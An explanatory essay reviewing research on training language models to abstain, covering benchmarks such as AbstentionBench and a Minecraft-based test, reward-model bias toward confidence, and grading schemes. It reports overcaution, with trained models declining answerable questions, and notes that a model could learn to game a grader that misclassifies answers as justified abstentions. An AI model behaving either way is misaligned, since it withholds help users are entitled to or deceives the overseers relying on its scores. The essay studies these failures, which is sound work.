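TIAR improves only slightly on TruthRL. Pan and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters on 656 questions and tested them on the 31 parts of *AbstentionBench*. Their main measure combines the share of a model's abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions it declined. TIAR did better than TruthRL on 17 of the 31 parts, but if the two methods were equally good, TIAR would still win at least 17 parts more than a third of the time. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 72.6% compared with 72.7%. Each result comes from one training run, and a weaker version of the adjustment made the model much worse, which suggests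 that training is sensitive to this setting. In the abstract, Pan and colleagues claim the best scores in five of six categories, but in the discussion of results they name only one category for one model and two for the other.

The same small language model graded the answers in both training and the final test. If it tends to misclassify some kinds of answer as justified abstentions, training could teach a model to write those answers, and the test results would wrongly show improvement.

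### Abstaining too often

A common objection to these methods is that the model may learn to say "I don't know" whenever a question looks difficult, even when it knows the answer. This happened with another method, in which Pan and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train a model to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer on questions beyond its knowledge. On one set of questions, its accuracy was 69.6%, while the other methods scored above 87%, because it declined too many questions it could have answered.

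Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, found the same with three models that other researchers had trained to abstain. Their benchmark has 700 questions about the game Minecraft that the models can answer using a collection of wiki pages, and 300 that they can't. One small model declined 36% of the unanswerable questions before this training and 89% afterwards, but it then attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. Other models that declined as many unanswerable questions were about equally reluctant to answer the rest, so the training made the model more cautious without making it better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

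More caution can still be an improvement if mistakes are very harmful. A model that declines half of the questions it could have answered would be annoying in a game guide but might be acceptable for drug doses. But developers set the confidence threshold for answering during training, before anybody knows what the model will be used for. Pan and colleagues describe a method that lets the user choose a threshold $t$ and gives abstentions a reward of $2t-1$. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct earns $2p-1$ on average, so answering earns a higher expected reward than abstaining exactly when $p$ is above $t$.

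Whatever the threshold, a grader should report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, as Ravikumar recommends, so that a hospital and a game company can each apply their own penalties to the same results. The test also has to include answerable questions, because a model that always says "I don't know" would get full marks on a test with only unanswerable ones.

### Hedged answers

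Fixing the benchmarks wouldn't be enough if human raters and reward models also penalised doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that people were biased against answers that express uncertainty in preference data used to train chatbots. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues (2024) found that reward models also gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, whether or not the answers were good.

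A preference for confidence is sometimes justified. If ibuprofen is safe with a patient's tablets, a plain "yes" is more useful than "possibly, but I can't be certain". The preference is harmful when it extends to wrong answers. Suppose a reward model gives a confident correct answer 2 points, a hedged answer 1 point and a confident wrong answer 1.5 points. Compared with hedging, being right gains 1 point and being wrong gains half a point, which is a penalty of $-0.5$ in the formula. Such a reward model is worse than a benchmark that ignores abstentions, because it rewards the model for sounding sure even when its answer is certain to be wrong.

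Raters can teach a model to sound confident even if they don't dislike doubt. A lay rater who can't check a claim about ibuprofen may reward whichever reply sounds surer. A pharmacist who prefers confident answers only when they are right would instead teach the model to sound confident when it is likely to be correct.

Some evidence suggests that training on ratings changes how sure a model is. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts from OpenAI showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, and matched it less well afterwards. But the charts can't show how much of this came from raters who disliked doubt. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one model through the stages of its later training and found that the process as a whole made it abstain more often when it should, except on questions that left out necessary details.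 The stage that reduced abstention was the last, which rewarded answers that a program could check. So in this model, scoring answers as right or wrong may have reduced abstention more than raters' preferences did.

A developer can test for a bias against hedging by writing pairs of replies that make the same claim, one plainly and one with a hedge. Pharmacists then mark each claim as true or false. Raters and reward models should prefer the plain version of true claims and the hedged version of false ones. If they prefer the plain version of both, the developer shouldn't use their overall preferences to teach the model how sure to sound.

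Graders also need to distinguish hedges such as "probably not" from non-answers. *AbstentionBench* counts a response as an abstention if it admits a lack of knowledge, adds caveats or points out that part of the question can't be answered, so "probably not" and "I don't know" could get the same label. This broad definition is reasonable for a benchmark that covers many kinds of bad question, but it doesn't record the estimate that a hedge gives.

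One way to keep the estimate is to ask the model for a probability. The measures Ravikumar recommends include the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A model that puts the chance of a false claim at 10% scores 0.01 if there is no false claim and 0.81 if there is one. A model that says 50% scores 0.25 either way. The score rewards an accurate "probably not", but models, like survey respondents, still need a separate option for "I don't know".

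### "I don't know" and "there is no such thing"

A model can also avoid a question by denying its premise. Thakur and colleagues designed their Minecraft benchmark to catch this. They gave the models wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025 and asked about things the wiki documented only later. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The pages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, but not copper.

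Three models failed to find how many points copper horse armor provides, which is 4. Gemma 4 31B replied that the pages didn't contain the answer and that it would need to know whether the item exists. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and would therefore provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, without the wiki pages, made up an answer of 8. Only the first reply acknowledges that information is missing. The second treats a failed search as proof that the item doesn't exist, which would be a serious mistake if the question were about a drug that regulators approved last month.

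Thakur and colleagues gave credit only for the first kind of response. They tested 27 models, some both with and without step-by-step thinking. On average, the models correctly abstained on 17% of the unanswerable questions without the wiki pages and 56% with them. When the models could request more pages, the figure fell to 46%, and accuracy on the answerable questions barely rose. In one case, a model first abstained on a question about an unfamiliar creature, then answered it using a page about a similar one. Neither larger nor newer models were reliably better at abstaining.

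Without the wiki pages, turning on thinking significantly reduced correct abstentions in eight of 13 models and increased them in none. Most of the lost abstentions became claims that the item didn't exist.

When Thakur and colleagues counted a denial ("that doesn't exist") as an abstention ("I don't know"), the findings about the wiki pages held, but the findings about thinking and newer models changed. A grader with a single "did not answer" category would have missed the shift from abstentions to denials, and might have rewarded it.

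The graders in this study could usually tell "I don't know" from "probably not". The language model that labelled the responses agreed with the majority of three people on 96% of a sample of 70. Most of the disagreements concerned replies that first admitted ignorance and then denied that the item existed. The bigger risk is therefore a grading scheme that doesn't separate the two answers. The benchmark may have made denials more common, because its instructions didn't mention that the game might contain items newer than the pages.

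Refusals also need their own category. Ravikumar points out that researchers use "abstention" both when a model lacks the answer and when a safety policy forbids it to answer. A model that won't describe how to take an overdose may have the answer, and a grader who counts its refusal as "I don't know" will misjudge its knowledge.

A denial is a claim about the world, so a grader should score it as one. Take a user who asks for the maximum dose of a drug, which may or may not exist. With a penalty of $c$ for mistakes, a grader could score the replies like this:

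| Model's reply | The drug exists | The drug doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | 1 | – |
| Gives any other dose | $-c$ | $-c$ |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| "There is no such drug" | $-c$ | 1 |

If $c$ is 3, the model should deny that the drug exists only if it is more than 75% sure. Failing to find the drug in an old database rarely justifies that much confidence, so a model with no other evidence does better to say "I don't know".
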